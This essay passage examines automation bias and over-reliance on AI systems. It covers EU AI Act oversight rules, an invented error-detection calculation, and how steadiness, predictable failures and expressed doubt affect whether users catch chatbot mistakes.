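Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how far a model should go in protecting people from their own decisions. The model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made. This guidance would suit the Claude users who sent messages they later felt weren't really theirs. It helps less with someone who asks a chatbot what to do before every small action and is happy to do so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

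### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it from running. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the article calls "automation bias". The article does not cover an ordinary chatbot that someone uses for recipes or homework.

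Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that other safety laws already cover.

Awareness is a weak requirement, because people can know about a risk and still fall into it. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator had been sure they wouldn't, and the people in the gauge experiments knew that their machine would miss faults. A provider might try to satisfy this part of the article by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, but research gives little reason to think that would change anyone's behaviour. Being able to override a system is more useful, but only to someone who notices that it is wrong. For some uses of biometric identification, such as face recognition,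 two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This should help if the second person doesn't assume the first was careful.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. EU law also calls for people to stay alert to these systems' errors, which may be harder when the systems are steadier.

### Do steadier systems let fewer errors through?

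The harm a system does depends partly on how many of its errors get past the user:

Undetected errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a system gives wrong answers 10 percent of the time, and its user detects 80 percent of them. A better system is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but the user relaxes (the figures are invented):

| | Error rate | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
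| Old system | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Better system, less watchful user | 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Better system, user never checks | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Fewer errors get through with the better system as long as its user catches at least some of them. If the user stops checking, this gain disappears, but the user is no worse off than before and has saved a lot of time.

A smaller improvement is riskier. If the error rate fell only from 10 to 5 percent, the user would have to keep catching at least 60 percent of errors to avoid letting more through than before. Careful users also have more to lose than careless ones. Someone who caught 95 percent of the old system's errors let through errors in only 0.5 percent of answers, and would have to keep catching 75 percent to do as well with a system that had a 2 percent error rate. Someone who never checked the old system gains from every improvement. Steadier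 systems may therefore help casual chatbot users more than hospitals or airlines with strict checks, unless those institutions keep up their checks.

Checking less would often be sensible. If checking an answer takes two minutes, someone who checks 100 answers from the old system spends 25 minutes for each error they detect. With the better system and the same care, they would spend 125 minutes per error.

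Nobody has measured how much detection of failures falls as a chatbot improves, so we cannot tell from the table what happens in practice. The gauge experiments show that detection can fall substantially, even when each failure is visible at a glance.

### Errors that are harder to find

The detection rate can also fall when users are as careful as before. Suppose the old system makes ten errors per 100 answers, eight obvious and two subtle, and the user catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. If the developer fixes the eight obvious errors, the detection rate drops from 80 percent to zero. The user has fewer mistakes to correct, which is a benefit, but is no safer because the same two errors still get through.

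This is the strongest reason to take seriously Ibrahim and colleagues' claim that errors become harder to detect as AI becomes more capable. Developers, like users, find obvious errors first. Better models may partly make up for this by helping people check, as the models that criticised their own summaries did. But a model's criticism is least likely to help with errors the model cannot recognise.

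Over-reliance also becomes harder to detect as systems make fewer errors, because an observer can see someone accept wrong answers only when the system gives them. To watch a person handle ten natural errors, a researcher would need about 100 answers from a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and about 1,000 from one that is wrong 1 percent of the time. A manager might see a year of good results both from an employee who checks every answer and from one who checks none. Drills with planted errors would reveal the difference sooner, but would also reduce trust somewhat.

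A better model can still leave people better off, even if its errors are harder to detect. If nobody checks the output, cutting the error rate from 10 to 1 percent still removes nine errors in ten. Harder detection matters most where people used to catch nearly every error, or where the few remaining errors are unusually harmful.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every undetected error equally. In the table, the better system with the less watchful user lets through 1.4 errors per 100 answers instead of 2. If each of those errors does on average 43 percent more harm than the old ones, the total harm is the same as before. The average harm depends on which errors the system stops making. It rises if a chatbot stops misspelling names but still confuses two drugs, and falls if the chatbot fixes the drug errors first.

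It also leaves out right answers that the user rejects. A wary user of the old system might catch 80 percent of its errors but also reject 5 percent of its right answers, or 4.5 of every 100 answers. If the user trusts the better system enough to stop rejecting right answers, the gain could outweigh the whole difference in undetected errors. The doctors who saw CORA's answers lost more by rejecting right ones than by accepting wrong ones.

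Loss of skill has the opposite effect and takes longer to appear. It lowers the detection rate, so a system that looked better in its first month could look worse after three years.

### The case for steadier systems

The best argument for steadiness is that people can learn where a steady system fails, as the owner in the bookkeeping example could with Agent A but not with Agent B. They can also share what they learn. If a chatbot gets the same tax rule wrong for everyone, one accountant can warn the others, and the developer can reproduce the error and fix it.

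This argument holds only if someone discovers the failure, which requires feedback or at least an occasional check, and if the system keeps failing in the same cases. An update can change those cases, as in the game with Marvin, so steadiness within one version helps less if the provider changes versions without notice. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend telling users about changes to a model so that they can adjust their expectations.

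### The case against

Users have less reason to check a steady system's answers. If the system also repeats its errors, users won't find them by asking the same question twice or comparing answers with friends, because everyone gets the same wrong answer.

This doesn't mean developers should make systems erratic to keep people alert. The changeable machine's failures in the gauge experiment were easy to see, but a chatbot's often aren't, and contradictions in a chatbot's explanations made people warier but not more accurate. Developers who made a chatbot erratic would expose all its users to errors in the hope that some would become more careful.

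The machine in the gauge study was steady only in how many faults it missed, so the result is also not evidence against making failures predictable. If it had always failed on the same gauge, people could have watched that gauge and safely ignored the other three.

### Uniform behaviour, foreseeable failures and signs of doubt

"Steadier" can therefore mean that a system behaves uniformly, that its failures are easy to foresee, or that it shows doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Another invented example shows how much each could help. A system gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong. The user has time to check 20, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

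| How the user chooses what to check | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random, because every answer looks alike | 2 | 8 |
| The 20 answers with the lowest confidence, discrimination 0.54 | about 2.4 | about 7.6 |
| The 20 answers with the lowest confidence, discrimination 0.75 | about 5 | about 5 |
| The 20 answers of a kind known to contain every error | 10 | 0 |

The calculation uses the lowest and highest discrimination scores from the Princeton tests of AI agents and assumes that confidence ratings follow a bell curve. At the lowest score, using the ratings to choose which answers to check is barely better than choosing at random, while at the highest it finds more than twice as many errors for the same effort.

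Uniform behaviour does not by itself help users find errors. It does let people build routines around a chatbot, and it spares those attached to the chatbot's manner the loss they would feel if it changed. But a uniformly confident tone hides differences in reliability that users need to see. To reduce over-reliance, it would be better for a chatbot to sound less sure when it is less likely to be right, even if that made its manner less consistent.

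Making failures foreseeable would help most, but this is hard to do with a language model. A developer can list broad weaknesses, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving the public plain summaries of how well models do at different tasks, since few people know what a score of 85 percent on a technical test means for them. Such summaries would work for a model that is bad at all foreign invoices, but would be less useful for one that counts the keys correctly in three photographs and miscounts them in a fourth, as the best models of late 2026 still do. OpenAI wants models to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, which may also make their behaviour harder to foresee, though a model that followed rules rigidly would fail in other ways when the rules didn't fit.

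Signs of doubt don't require the user to know the system's weaknesses in advance, and they can work for failures that follow no simple pattern. But they depend on the model's ability to recognise its own errors, which has improved slowly. People may also come to treat the absence of doubt as proof that an answer is right, which is a new form of over-reliance. In the example with a discrimination score of 0.75, a user who checked only the 20 doubtful answers would still accept five wrong ones that the system had presented with relative confidence.
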